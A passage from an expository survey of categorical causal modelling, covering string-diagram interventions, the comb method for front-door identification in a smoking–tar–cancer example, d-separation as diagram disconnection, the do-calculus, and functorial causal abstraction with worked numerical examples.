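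For the graph X → Y, the effect [Y‖X] is the box for Y. For Y → X, it is a discard on X beside an unconnected box for Y. The second diagram has no connection from X to Y, so we can tell that X has no influence on Y without knowing any probabilities. A functor F into FStoch maps these two diagrams to the two channels that opening X produced.

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* uses a shorter rule. It keeps only the diagrams in the free Markov category in which each mechanism box appears at most once, and identifies them with the interventional distributions P(B | do(A)). Repeated boxes are excluded because each mechanism is taken to operate once in any given case, and two copies of a box would sample the same variable twice.

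For example, let U be a common cause of A and B, and let A also affect B. Suppose that U is a fair coin, A copies U, and B is 1 exactly when A and U agree. Without intervention, B is always 1. Under do(A = 0) or do(A = 1), B is 1 with probability one half. Now suppose we stack the diagram for the effect of A on B on top of the diagram that generates A by itself. Each contains the box for U, so the combined diagram contains it twice and represents two independent coin tosses. B is then 1 with probability one half, as in a randomised trial that assigns A at its usual frequency, rather than always 1, as in the undisturbed system.

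Yin and Zhang determine exactly when this kind of stacking reproduces the original joint distribution. For two variables A and B, generating A and then applying the effect of A on B reproduces their joint distribution if and only if B does not affect A and no common cause reaches the two by separate routes. Their general theorem also allows a set of variables u as inputs, and then only routes that avoid u count.

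In the example, both parts of the stack obey the shorter rule, but the whole stack does not. The diagrams that obey the rule are therefore not closed under composition and do not form a category, although *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* describes them as one.

The other difficulty is that the rule can allow more than one diagram for the same inputs and outputs, contrary to a proposition in the paper. In the graph X → Y, one diagram from X to Y feeds the input into the box for Y. Another discards the input, generates a fresh X from its own box, and feeds that into the box for Y. Neither uses any box twice. The first gives a probability of 0.2 or 0.8 for Y = 1, depending on the input, while the second always gives 0.5. The missing condition is that a variable supplied as an input must not also have its own box in the diagram. Yin and Zhang's construction builds in this condition,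 and Lorenz and Tull's later paper states it explicitly. There, a diagram whose inputs and outputs contain no repeats is unique if no box occurs twice, no input variable has a box, and every box has a path to an output. In a Markov category, normalisation removes any box without such a path.

### Intervention points inside the diagram

In all of these accounts, the models before and after an intervention are two different diagrams, or two functors. *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Sarkis and Zanasi, 2025) extends the diagrams so that one diagram covers both. Besides inputs and outputs, a box may have grading wires, which carry parameters. For interventions, Sarkis and Zanasi add one box, an intervention point, with one input, one output and one grading wire. All ordinary wires carry binary values.

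Regrading means connecting something to a grading wire. Connecting "do nothing" replaces the intervention point with a plain wire. Connecting a number p between 0 and 1 replaces the point with a discard followed by a new value, which is 1 with probability p. By a further law, if a point's output goes straight into a discard, both the point and its parameter can be removed.

Suppose the box for X in the graph X → Y has an intervention point on its output wire, before any copying. If the intervention is "do nothing", the diagram gives the original joint distribution. If the intervention sets X to 1 with probability p, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.2 + 0.6p, which is 0.8 when p = 1. In the graph Y → X, the same intervention on X leaves the probability that Y = 1 at 0.5 for every p.

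A point can go on any wire, including a single branch above a copy map. On a branch, it changes the value that one child receives without changing the variable itself or its other children. In Lorenz and Tull's framework, the same change is an intervention on the child's mechanism.

A diagram with several intervention points represents a function that assigns a table of probabilities to every combination of settings. Each point has its own setting, so two points cannot share one that is still undecided. Successive changes also work differently from do-interventions, because choosing a setting for a point removes its grading wire, and the choice cannot then be changed.

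The functions in this interpretation include some that no causal model could produce. One, for example, outputs 1 if nobody intervenes and 0 under every intervention. No diagram built from the rules represents that function, so the interpretation is larger than it needs to be. Sarkis and Zanasi leave open whether their laws suffice to prove every equation between diagrams that holds in this interpretation. Their intervention points also cover only some breaking interventions. The new value can't depend on the old one, which excludes the soft interventions described earlier.

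### What each account can express

For a do-intervention on a binary variable X, all the accounts give the same probabilities. One can cut X and condition on a value, open X and feed the value in, apply F to the effect morphism, or set an intervention point to 0 or 1. Each method removes the influence of X's parents and keeps the other mechanisms, and each requires a diagram as well as the joint distribution. The accounts have different strengths for other kinds of intervention.

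| Account | Form of an intervention | Distinctive strength |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues | An endofunctor of the syntax category | One operation acts on every diagram and every Bayesian network with the same graph |
| Lorenz and Tull | New mechanisms, or an opened variable | Mechanisms can respond to their old output or to new parents |
| Yin and Zhang; *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* | A morphism of the free Markov category | Equations between effects follow from the graph, without any probabilities |
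| Sarkis and Zanasi | A setting for a point in the diagram | One diagram contains the undisturbed model as well as its interventions |

An undecided intervention point includes the option of leaving the system alone, whereas opening a variable X rules that option out because it removes X's mechanism.

For causal abstraction, the more important distinction is between an open variable and a chosen value. Suppose a coarse version of the chain merges the values 1 and 2 of Y. Opening the coarse variable corresponds to a single diagram in the fine model, the one with Y opened. Setting the coarse variable to its merged value corresponds to both do(Y = 1) and do(Y = 2). Interventions can therefore be translated from the coarse model to the fine one if the value is left open, but with particular values it is more natural to go from fine to coarse.

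## What can be proved from the diagrams

Computing an intervention by opening or cutting a box requires the tables in the remaining boxes. Researchers often lack some of these tables because they could not measure every variable. They may have only an assumed graph and a joint distribution of the variables they did measure. A causal effect is identifiable if it is the same in every model with that graph and that observed distribution.

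In the previous section's two-variable example, the effect of X on Y was not identifiable when the two had a hidden common cause, because the data were consistent with any value from 0.4 to 0.9. Measuring a third variable can make the effect identifiable.

### Smoking, tar and cancer

Jacobs and colleagues adapt an example from Pearl's textbook. A scientist observes that smokers get cancer more often and concludes that smoking causes cancer. A tobacco company replies that a hidden common cause H, such as a genetic condition or a stressful job, may lead people both to smoke and to get cancer. The variables are smoking (S), tar in the lungs (T) and cancer (C), with these invented probabilities:

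| | C = 0 | C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| S = 0, T = 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| S = 0, T = 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| S = 1, T = 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| S = 1, T = 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Sixty-eight per cent of smokers have cancer (0.25/0.37), against 19 per cent of non-smokers (0.12/0.63). If we ignore tar and allow for H, we can conclude from these figures only that the probability of cancer is between 0.25 and 0.88 under do(S = 1) and between 0.12 and 0.49 under do(S = 0), so smoking might even reduce the risk of cancer.

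The scientist then proposes a diagram in which tar carries the whole effect. H feeds the boxes for S and C, S feeds the box for T, and T feeds the box for C. No wire runs from H to T or directly from S to C.

Suppose we take the box for T out of this diagram. The rest outputs a value of S, then takes in a value of T, then outputs a value of C. A diagram with a gap of this kind is called a comb, a notion that comes from the study of quantum channels. Formally, this comb is a channel f from T to S ⊗ C with one extra property: if we discard C, the input T makes no difference to S. Filling the gap with a channel g from S to T gives back the joint distribution:

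P(s, t, c) = g(t | s) f(s, c | t)

The formula looks circular because S is an output of f and also helps determine f's input T. This would be a problem if f were an arbitrary channel. If f set S equal to T and g copied S back to T, two assignments would be consistent, each with weight 1, and the "probabilities" would add up to 2. If g flipped the value instead, they would add up to 0. The extra property of a comb prevents this, and Jacobs and colleagues prove that filling a comb with a channel always gives a channel. They do the calculation in the category of tables with arbitrary non-negative entries, where wires can bend back.

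Their main theorem is that every joint distribution of three variables on finite sets, if it has no zero entries, factorises into a comb and a channel in exactly one way. The channel g is the conditional probability P(t | s), and dividing the joint distribution by it gives the comb. Here g produces tar with probability 0.03/0.63, or 0.048, for non-smokers and 0.22/0.37, or 0.595, for smokers. The comb is this table:

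| | S = 0, C = 0 | S = 0, C = 1 | S = 1, C = 0 | S = 1, C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 0.525 | 0.105 | 0.247 | 0.123 |
| T = 1 | 0.210 | 0.420 | 0.034 | 0.336 |

In both rows the probability of S = 1 is 0.37, as the definition of a comb requires. The tables for H, S and C separately remain unknown, but the surgery doesn't need them. Cutting S discards the value of S that comes out of the comb and feeds a new one into g. With the comb's own S discarded, the probability of cancer is 0.105 + 0.123 = 0.228 without tar and 0.420 + 0.336 = 0.756 with it. The effect of smoking follows:

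P(C = 1 | do(S = 0)) = 0.952 × 0.228 + 0.048 × 0.756 = 0.253

P(C = 1 | do(S = 1)) = 0.405 × 0.228 + 0.595 × 0.756 = 0.542

So smoking roughly doubles the risk of cancer in this example, although in the raw figures smokers get cancer about 3.5 times as often as non-smokers. (Jacobs and colleagues print one entry of the full interventional distribution as 0.38 when it should be 0.37, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) With other tables, smoking can have no effect or a protective one even though the raw correlation is equally strong.

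The answer depends on the two missing wires, and we cannot test from the data whether leaving them out is correct. Any joint distribution of S, T and C fits the scientist's diagram, because H could be a variable that S copies. If there were no hidden cause and smoking also acted on cancer directly, the same table would give 0.676 for do(S = 1).

### When the comb method applies

Jacobs and colleagues extend the argument to an intervention on one variable X in a larger diagram. Let g be a part of the diagram that contains every box with X as an input, but not the box for X itself. The rest must form a comb around g, with some boxes below it and some above. Hidden wires may run from the lower boxes to the upper ones, as H does, but every wire into or out of g must also be an output of the diagram. The distribution after cutting X can then be computed from the observed one.

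This covers the front-door and back-door criteria, two well-known special cases for a single variable. The front-door criterion applies to the smoking example, where an observed variable carries the effect. The back-door criterion applies when observed variables account for all the confounding. Fong's invented trial is an example if blood pressure influences who receives treatment, since the trial records blood pressure.

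Jacobs and colleagues argue that their condition matches one that Jin Tian and Judea Pearl published in 2002, provided every hidden variable has no parents and exactly two observed children. Tian and Pearl require that no chain of hidden common causes link X to any of its children. In the smoking example, H links smoking to cancer, but cancer is no longer a child of smoking once tar is in the diagram. Tian and Pearl's condition is also necessary for computing the whole distribution after an intervention on one variable. Jacobs and colleagues prove only that their condition is sufficient, and leave necessity and interventions on several variables at once to later work.

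Full support, the requirement that no entry is zero, guarantees that the comb is unique. If every smoker had tar and no non-smoker did, g would contain zeros, and the data would give no information about smokers without tar. Many combs would then fit the data but give different predictions. The uniqueness proof divides only by P(t | s), so the comb is unique if every combination of S and T occurs, even if some entries involving C are zero.

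*Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality* (Jacobs, Széles and Stein, 2025) reaches the same numbers, 0.2535 and 0.5423, without combs. It allows tables whose rows add up to less than 1 and draws a shaded box around any part of a diagram that needs rescaling. Its new rule removes a shaded box when the distribution or channel involved has full support, so a calculation can start and end with ordinary channels.

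Their derivation also makes it clearer why a hidden cause can drop out. Suppose we draw a smoking status s′ at the rate found in the population and then draw H from its distribution given s′. Overall, H has the same distribution as before. We may therefore generate H this way when computing C, and the combined step from s′ and T to C is just P(C | s′, T), which the data contain. The result is the front-door formula:

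P(c | do(s)) = Σ_t P(t | s) Σ_s′ P(s′) P(c | s′, t)

The same rules can be used to calculate counterfactuals if the functions and noise distributions are already known. One makes two copies of the functions, one for what happened and one for what would have happened, and gives both the same noise. In a medical example from the 2025 paper, treatment lowers the probability of survival from 0.4 to 0.25. The probability that a patient would have survived with treatment is 1/46 (about 2 per cent) if they died untreated, and 49/454 (about 11 per cent) if they survived untreated. The diagrammatic calculation gives a single channel containing the counterfactual probabilities for every combination of treatment and outcome.

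### Conditional independence as disconnection

The smoking diagram is compatible with every joint distribution of its observed variables, but many diagrams imply that some variables are independent once the values of others are known, and data can contradict that. The standard way to find these independences is d-separation, which examines each path between two variables in the graph. It has separate rules for chains, common causes and colliders, which are variables where two arrows on the path meet.

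Fritz and Klingler replace the rules about paths with a test on the string diagram, based on an idea of the physicist Rob Spekkens. To find out whether a set of outputs Z separates X from Y:

1. Discard every output other than X, Y and Z, and remove any boxes that become redundant.
2. Delete the wires in Z.
3. Check whether X and Y are still connected, following wires and boxes in any direction.

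One variable separates two others if deleting its wire from the string diagram leaves them unconnected. For the chain X → Y → Z, deleting the wire for Y leaves the boxes for X and Z unconnected, so X and Z are independent given Y.

For a collider, let A and B be two independent fair coins and let M be 1 exactly when they agree. If we condition on nothing, step 1 discards M, so its box vanishes and A and B are left unconnected. If we condition on M, its box stays. Step 2 deletes only the box's output wire, so the wires for A and B still meet at the box. The coins are indeed dependent given M, because they always agree when M is 1.

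If we add a report R that gives the value of M correctly 90 per cent of the time, conditioning on R alone also keeps the box for M in the diagram, because the box for R uses its output. A and B remain connected, and if R is 1 they agree with probability 0.9. The classical definition needs an explicit clause about the descendants of a collider to cover this case. In the diagram, it follows from the rule that a box disappears only if nothing uses its output. Fritz and Klingler prove that their test and the classical one always agree on DAGs.

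Their main theorem connects the test to causal compatibility. It assumes that every variable is an output, that no type of box occurs twice, and that the target Markov category has a property called conditionals, explained below. For a distribution or channel p, three statements are then equivalent:

- p is compatible with the diagram.
- Whenever Z separates X from Y in the diagram, X and Y are independent given Z in p.
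- The outputs of each box are independent, given the box's inputs, of all other variables that are not their descendants.

The last statement makes the criterion practical because it requires only one check per box. If the diagram has inputs, conditional independence is not symmetric. "X is independent of Y given Z" then means that X can be generated from Z alone, while Y may still depend on the inputs.

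### Why conditionals matter

A Markov category has conditionals if one can divide every channel from A to X ⊗ Y into two stages, first generating X from A and then generating Y from A and X together. In FStoch this is the familiar equation

P(x, y | a) = P(x | a) P(y | x, a)

with arbitrary values for the last factor when P(x | a) is 0.

The chain X → Y → Z shows where the proof needs this. The model generates X, then Y from X, then Z from Y, but to show that X and Z are independent given Y, we need a diagram that generates Y first and then X and Z separately from Y. This requires a channel from Y back to X, as in the earlier calculation that Y = 2 makes X = 1 about 83 per cent likely. The syntax category has no such channel, so the target category must have one. Fritz and Klingler's proof adds the boxes of the diagram one at a time and uses a conditional whenever a new box requires the order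 of generation to change.

FStoch has conditionals, and so do the category of linear maps with Gaussian noise and the category of channels between standard Borel spaces. Fritz and Klingler show that the categories of functions and of multivalued functions between finite sets do too. Stoch, which allows arbitrary measurable spaces, does not have conditionals. In Stoch the independences still imply compatibility, but the proof of the converse no longer applies.

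One proof therefore gives a different concrete result in each category. For Gaussian variables in the chain, the correlation between X and Z is the product of the other two correlations. For multivalued functions, if x can occur with y, and z can occur with y, then all three can occur together.

The theorem also needs its other assumptions. For example, the earlier pair of coins with different biases passes every independence test for the diagram with two unconnected boxes of the same type, but is incompatible with that diagram. Fritz and Klingler leave open whether a version of the theorem holds for repeated boxes.

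When there are hidden variables, separation still implies independence, but satisfying all the independences no longer guarantees compatibility. Suppose each pair among X, Y and Z shares a hidden cause, the hidden causes are independent, and there are no other arrows. No two observed variables are ever separated, so the separation test imposes no conditions. But X, Y and Z can't be three fair coins that always agree. If X always equals Y, it can depend only on the cause it shares with Y, and if it always equals Z, it can depend only on the cause it shares with Z. Because those causes are independent, X would have to be constant.

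### The causal core of the do-calculus

Pearl's do-calculus consists of three rules for rewriting probabilities that involve interventions. Yin and Zhang derive simpler versions of all three from the causal-effect diagrams of the previous section. Their conditions refer to two kinds of route from Z to Y. A forward route follows the arrows from Z to Y. A backward route either follows the arrows from Y to Z, or consists of two separate directed paths that start at a common cause and end at Z and Y. For finite sets and mechanisms with no zero probabilities, the rules are:

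- **Rule 1:** P(Y | do(X), Z) = P(Y | do(X)), if every route of either kind passes through X.
- **Rule 2:** P(Y | do(X), do(Z)) = P(Y | do(X), Z), if every backward route passes through X.
- **Rule 3:** P(Y | do(X), do(Z)) = P(Y | do(X)), if every forward route passes through X.

Each rule of the do-calculus comes from an equation between diagrams. Under the condition for Rule 1, the joint effect of X on Y and Z splits into two diagrams, each with its own copy of X. Rule 2 comes from the previous section's theorem on when generating one variable and then applying its effect on another reproduces their joint distribution. For Rule 3, the joint effect of X and Z on Y equals the effect of X on Y next to a discard on Z.

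Yin and Zhang prove that these equations hold in the syntax category exactly when the graph meets the conditions on routes. A functor preserves equations, so they then hold in every model with that graph, whether its mechanisms are probabilities, functions or relations. A particular model may satisfy further equations. For instance, the equation behind Rule 2 always holds in a model made only of functions.

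Pearl's own rules are more general because each allows conditioning on a further set of observed variables W. They need d-separation because conditioning on W can open a path through a collider. When W is empty, Pearl's rules reduce to the simpler ones.

Despite this restriction, Yin and Zhang show that the simpler rules, together with ordinary probability theory, imply the full do-calculus for causal Bayesian networks. Take a variable V with parents Pa(V), and let N be all the variables that are not descendants of V. Then

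P(V | do(Pa(V))) = P(V | Pa(V)), by Rule 2

P(V | do(N)) = P(V | N), by Rule 2

P(V | do(N)) = P(V | do(Pa(V))), by Rule 3

and therefore P(V | N) = P(V | Pa(V)). Once its parents are known, V is independent of its other non-descendants, which gives the factorisation of the joint distribution into mechanisms. The same argument after an intervention gives the truncated factorisation, and all of Pearl's rules follow from that. Rule 1 isn't needed as a separate assumption, since it follows from the other two.

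This is an equivalence in what the rules imply, and it doesn't make every derivation shorter. In the smoking example, Rule 2 gives P(T | do(S)) = P(T | S) immediately. But deriving the front-door formula also requires

P(C | do(T), S) = P(C | T, S)

which exchanges an intervention on T for an observation while conditioning on S. Pearl's second rule allows this in one step. None of the simpler rules has this form, so one has to return to the factorisation, hidden variable included, and derive the equation from there.

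*On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) shows that the rules of the do-calculus, together with standard probability manipulations, cannot derive every identifiable effect when the input is an arbitrary collection of distributions. The paper confirms that the do-calculus is complete, meaning that it can derive every identifiable effect, in the classical case, where the input is the full distribution of the observed variables, and in some extensions that use experimental data. The counterexample has four observed variables, X, W, Z and T, and one hidden variable. The distributions of the pairs (X, Z), (X, T) and (Z, W) determine the distribution of (W, T), but no sequence of rules derives it. Yin and Zhang's rules are special cases of Pearl's, so applying them in the same way cannot derive it either.

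### What the diagrams add to the classical proofs

For d-separation, the main gain is that one proof covers many kinds of variable. The result for continuous variables had already been proved, including by Forré and Mooij (2017) for standard Borel spaces. Fritz and Klingler credit this and other earlier proofs in their 2023 version, though their extended abstract from July 2022 presented the result as apparently the first of its kind. The diagrams add a shorter test and an extension to models with inputs, boxes with several outputs, and mechanisms without numerical probabilities.

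Yin and Zhang's equations between diagrams are just as general, although turning them into the three rules above requires conditional probabilities and mechanisms without zeros. The identification results are narrower. Jacobs and colleagues prove the comb theorem only for finite sets, though they are optimistic about extending it to continuous variables. The 2025 method relies on a law under which two channels are equal if they agree after one output is compared with a fixed value. This law fails for standard Borel spaces, essentially because a continuous variable takes any particular value with probability 0.

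The diagrammatic results on identification are also weaker than the classical algorithms. For any set of interventions, those algorithms decide whether the observed distribution determines the effect, and they return a formula if it does. The comb theorem gives only a sufficient condition, for one intervention at a time. Lorenz and Tull give a diagrammatic algorithm for one class of counterfactual questions.

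None of these theorems covers feedback. Fritz and Klingler's definition of a string diagram excludes cycles, and Yin and Zhang start from a DAG. One can't simply join an output to an earlier input, because a cyclic model may have several consistent solutions or none, as the earlier loops whose weights added up to 2 or 0 show. Such a model needs an extra rule to produce a probability distribution. Forré and Mooij's work does cover graphical models with cycles and hidden variables.

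## Abstraction defined mechanism by mechanism

A natural transformation compares two functors that start from the same category. Two causal models with the same graph are such functors, and Fong used natural transformations as the maps between them. But a coarse model usually has a smaller graph than the fine one, so its functor starts from a different syntax category. Comparing the models then requires a functor between the two syntax categories, which can run in either direction. In both cases, an abstraction must satisfy one equation for each mechanism.

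### From the fine graph to the coarse graph

Otsuka and Saigo (2022), in *On the Equivalence of Causal Models*, assume that two models of the same physical system must at least agree about what causes what. They therefore require a graph homomorphism from the fine graph G to the coarse graph H. This is a function φ on variables such that if G has an arrow from X to Y, then H has one from φ(X) to φ(Y). The function extends to a functor Φ between the syntax categories, and Φ sends the mechanism box for Y to the box for φ(Y).

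A coarse model F_H is then a Φ-abstraction of a fine model F_G if there is a natural transformation α from F_G to F_H ∘ Φ. For a mechanism f from X to Y, this means

α_Y ∘ F_G(f) = F_H(Φ(f)) ∘ α_X

Each α_X is a table of probabilities that translates values of X into values of φ(X). Category theorists draw the equation as a square, with the two mechanisms as one pair of opposite sides and the two translations as the other. They say the square commutes when the equation holds.

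The main argument for this definition is that it requires fewer checks. A model with 20 variables has only 20 mechanisms, but it has about a million sets of variables on which someone could intervene, and each set allows many combinations of values. If the squares for two mechanisms commute, so does the square for one mechanism followed by the other, because one can move the translation past each mechanism in turn.

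Interventions then need no separate treatment. Otsuka and Saigo prove that cutting a coarse variable corresponds to cutting every fine variable that φ sends to it, and that translating before or after the cut gives the same result. They allow any replacement distribution, not just the uniform one that Jacobs and colleagues use, as long as the new coarse distribution is the translation of the new fine one. For finite models, every Φ-abstraction is therefore an exact transformation in the sense of Rubenstein and colleagues, even though the definition of a Φ-abstraction does not list permitted interventions. The converse is false, since some pairs of models count as exact transformations only because the list of interventions is short. Otsuka and Saigo exclude these pairs by comparing the graphs.

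Their numerical example has a variable X that affects Y and Z, and φ merges Y and Z into a single variable W. The functor Φ sends both branches of the fine diagram to the same coarse box, but the diagram keeps its two branches. Otsuka and Saigo compare an arrow in a causal graph to the statement that a theorem is provable, and a box in a string diagram to a particular proof. The arrow from X to W doesn't record how many routes connect them, whereas the diagram does, so one can compare the models route by route. (In the printed tables, the two sides of the equation agree for only two of the three values of X. For the third they give 0.31 and 0.39, and changing one translation probability from 0.3 to about 0.05 repairs the example.)

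The translations in this example involve chance, which allows some uninformative abstractions. In the chain X → Y → Z, for instance, one could use the mechanism for Y as the translation of X, pick any translation α_Y, and use α_Y again as the coarse mechanism. Both sides of the equation are then the same composite, whatever the tables contain, but the coarse version of X is just Y. Otsuka and Saigo list this as a trivial case and concentrate on deterministic translations, for which they state exactly when a coarse mechanism exists.

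A more serious difficulty is that α translates each fine variable separately. Total cholesterol depends on both low-density and high-density cholesterol, so translating either one alone cannot produce it. Otsuka and Saigo discuss this example using a function on pairs of values, but their definition does not allow such a function.

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* raises a similar objection with the chain A → B → C. Merging all three variables into one, whose values are triples (a, b, c), loses no information, so it ought to be the simplest possible abstraction. But α would have to map each value of A to a triple, and a value of A does not determine the values of B and C. The graph condition already rules this case out, because the arrow from A to B would have to map to an arrow from the merged variable to itself, which a DAG cannot have.

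Leaving out B is also impossible, because the fine graph has a path of two arrows and the coarse graph A → C has no path of that length for φ to send it to. Lorenz and Tull conclude that Otsuka and Saigo's notion suits "equivalent" models better than genuine abstractions. Full equivalence in their sense, where every translation is invertible, is even stricter, since it only allows renaming values.

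### From coarse mechanisms to fine diagrams

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* avoids these problems by reversing the functor between the syntax categories. Its functor ι (iota) sends each coarse variable to a cluster of fine variables, and each coarse mechanism box to a diagram of fine boxes. An abstraction consists of this functor and a natural transformation τ from F_L ∘ ι to F_H whose components are all deterministic, where F_L is the fine, low-level model. If c_A is the mechanism box for a coarse variable A, the condition is

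τ_A ∘ F_L(ι(c_A)) = F_H(c_A) ∘ τ_Pa(A)

On the left, the fine mechanisms are applied first and then the translation; on the right, the translation is applied first and then the coarse mechanism. The functor must also preserve the class of diagrams in which no box occurs twice. Lorenz and Tull later corrected this condition.

The definition separates two kinds of coarsening: ι groups variables, and τ groups values. It handles all three of the difficult cases.

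- To merge A → B → C, ι sends the single coarse variable to the list A, B, C and its box to the whole network diagram. Every τ is the identity.
- To leave Y out of the chain X → Y → Z, ι sends the coarse box for Z to the fine box for Z stacked on the fine box for Y. The coarse mechanism is then the channel from X to Z calculated earlier.
- For total cholesterol, ι sends the coarse variable to the pair of components, and τ adds them. The coarse box for total cholesterol becomes a diagram that copies the diet into two boxes, one for each component.

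The cholesterol model now has the right form, but its square for heart disease commutes only if all pairs of components with the same total give the same risk.

Requiring τ to be deterministic does more than exclude the trivial abstractions. A deterministic map passes through copy maps, so the equation extends from single boxes to diagrams in which one variable has several children. It also extends to products, which means that τ translates each cluster separately, as in a constructive abstraction. (The paper sketches looser functors for cases where the concepts of interest don't line up with separate variables.)

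Abstractions of this kind compose, so an abstraction of an abstraction is an abstraction of the original model. A follow-up paper, *One Model to Rule Them All* (Englberger and Dhami, 2026), uses this structure to combine models. It defines a category whose morphisms are surjective maps that commute with interventions. If two detailed models share an abstraction, a standard construction called a pullback merges them into one model that has both as abstractions. The pullback doesn't always exist, but the paper gives sufficient conditions on the graphs and the sets of values.

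### Which coarse graphs are allowed

In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, every coarse graph comes from the fine graph by repeating two operations.

- **Merging** replaces two variables with one, which keeps all the arrows that connected either of them to the rest of the graph.
- **Deleting** removes a variable and draws arrows from its parents to its child. The variable may have at most one child.

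Merging variables must produce another DAG, so one can't merge X and Z in the chain X → Y → Z while leaving Y separate. The merged variable would be both a cause and an effect of Y.

The restriction on deleting keeps common causes from being removed. If A and B both copy a fair coin U, removing U would leave a graph without arrows, in which A and B are independent. Putting the box for U inside both coarse mechanisms would still leave them independent, because the two boxes would represent separate coin tosses. If A and B are merged first, U has only one child and can be deleted safely, because the merged mechanism contains a single box for U.

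These operations matter for identification because researchers often know how groups of variables affect each other but not the arrows within each group. Tara Anand and colleagues proved in 2023 that the rules of Pearl's do-calculus remain valid on a graph of clusters, even with hidden common causes. Any equation derived by these rules on the clustered graph holds in every fine-grained model whose graph produces that clustered graph. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* extends the result to graphs formed by deleting variables as well as clustering them.

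The proof uses Fritz and Klingler's test for conditional independence. The functor ι sends unconnected diagrams to unconnected diagrams, so any separation that a rule requires in the clustered graph also holds in the fine graph, where the ordinary rule applies. The theorem is about grouping variables, not values, so it involves ι but not τ.

*Note on the identification of total effect in Cluster-DAGs with cycles* (2025) describes the alternative of listing every fine graph compatible with the clustered one and checking the effect in each. The number of these graphs grows very quickly with cluster size. *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (2025) extends the rules to arbitrary clusterings, including those that create cycles. One does not need to know how many variables a cluster contains, because treating a cluster of unknown size as if it had three variables still leads only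 to valid conclusions.

An effect that is identifiable in the clustered graph is also identifiable in the fine graph, but the converse can fail. In the smoking example, the effect of smoking on cancer is identifiable only because the graph includes tar. Deleting tar is a legitimate operation, since cancer is its only child, but it leaves just an arrow from smoking to cancer and a hidden common cause of both, so the effect is no longer identifiable. Merging tar with cancer has a similar result, because the clustered graph no longer shows that the hidden cause affects cancer but not tar.

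Nykänen, Tabell and colleagues (2026), in *Invariance of Clustering Operations in Causal Effect Identification*, look for clusters that preserve both identifiability and non-identifiability, at least for effects that don't involve the clustered variables themselves. One of their conditions, coherence, requires a directed path through the cluster from each of its parents to each of its children. Without it, merging can introduce a false causal connection. If A affects T₁, T₂ affects B, and nothing links T₁ to T₂, then A has no effect on B, but merging T₁ and T₂ creates a path from A to B. If A and T₁ also share a hidden cause, the effect of A on B is identifiable in the fine graph, where it is zero, but not in the clustered graph. Coherence isn't enough by itself, and they add conditions on how hidden common causes connect the variables.

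*Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2025) shows an equivalence between this work on clustered graphs and definitions based on maps between values, including constructive abstraction.

### Merging two values in the chain

Another example keeps all three variables of the original chain X → Y → Z, but merges the values 1 and 2 of Y into a single value, "high", and renames 0 "low". The graph stays the same, so ι is the identity. The map τ merges the values of Y in this way and leaves X and Z unchanged.

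The square for Y commutes as long as the coarse table contains the right sums. Y is high with probability 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 when X is 0, and 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 when X is 1. The square for Z is a stricter condition because one coarse entry must replace two fine ones. It commutes here because Z equals 1 with probability 0.7 whether Y is 1 or 2. In the coarse mechanism, Z therefore equals 1 with probability 0.1 when Y is low and 0.7 when Y is high. The square for X commutes because X has the same distribution in both models.

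Stacking the two coarse mechanisms gives the same answers as the fine chain:

P(Z = 1 | X = 0) = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.34

P(Z = 1 | X = 1) = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.58

The fine and coarse models also agree about interventions on Y. Both do(Y = 1) and do(Y = 2) translate to setting the coarse variable to high, and all three interventions make Z equal 1 with probability 0.7. Setting Y to a random mixture of 1 and 2 also gives 0.7.

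Otsuka and Saigo call the condition on Z's mechanism "causal homogeneity". In general, a mechanism's input and output may both have merged values. The mechanism is causally homogeneous if all the fine inputs in a cluster give the same total probability to each cluster of outputs. They prove that, when the translations are deterministic, a coarse mechanism exists if and only if the fine one is causally homogeneous. The shared totals are then the entries of the coarse table. Probabilists call this condition lumpability when they merge the states of a Markov chain.

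Because the condition concerns totals, coarsening the effect can make it easier to coarsen the cause. Suppose Z has three values, with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 when Y is 1, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 when Y is 2. We can't merge the two values of Y while keeping all three values of Z. If we also merge the last two values of Z, both distributions become 0.3 and 0.7, and the square commutes.

The condition on Z also doesn't depend on the mechanism for Y. If a soft intervention changes how X affects Y, the coarse table for Y needs new entries, but the square for Z still commutes. An abstraction that meets the condition therefore still holds when other parts of the model change. Comparing a few overall input–output results wouldn't guarantee this.

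### Grouping values by their causes

Causal homogeneity fails if the values in a cluster have different effects. Suppose that the cluster high contains Y = 1 and Y = 2, and that Z equals 1 with probability 0.7 when Y is 1 and 0.9 when Y is 2. No single coarse entry for high can equal both probabilities, so the square for Z doesn't commute.

The coarse chain can still be useful, because the values 1 and 2 now occur in the ratio 3:1 whether X is 0 or 1. Once we know that Y is high, X gives no further information about which of the two values Y has. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* covers this case by reversing the natural transformation, so that it consists of channels ε from coarse values to fine ones instead of maps τ from fine values to coarse ones. Translating down with ε and back up with τ must change nothing. The paper calls this an effect-focused abstraction, because it treats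 the variable as an effect and groups values that its causes influence in the same way.

In the altered chain, ε sends low to 0, and sends high to 1 with probability 0.75 and to 2 with probability 0.25. The reversed square for Y requires the coarse mechanism followed by ε to reproduce the fine mechanism. It does: splitting 0.4 in the ratio 3:1 gives 0.3 and 0.1, and splitting 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.2. The reversed square for Z determines the coarse entry for high:

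P(Z = 1 | high) = 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.75

The coarse chain then gives Z = 1 with probability 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.36 when X is 0, and 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.62 when X is 1. The fine chain gives the same two probabilities.

| | Original chain | Altered chain |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of Y = 1 to Y = 2 when X = 0 | 3:1 | 3:1 |
| Ratio of Y = 1 to Y = 2 when X = 1 | 3:5 | 3:1 |
| Probability that Z = 1 when Y = 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
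| Probability that Z = 1 when Y = 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
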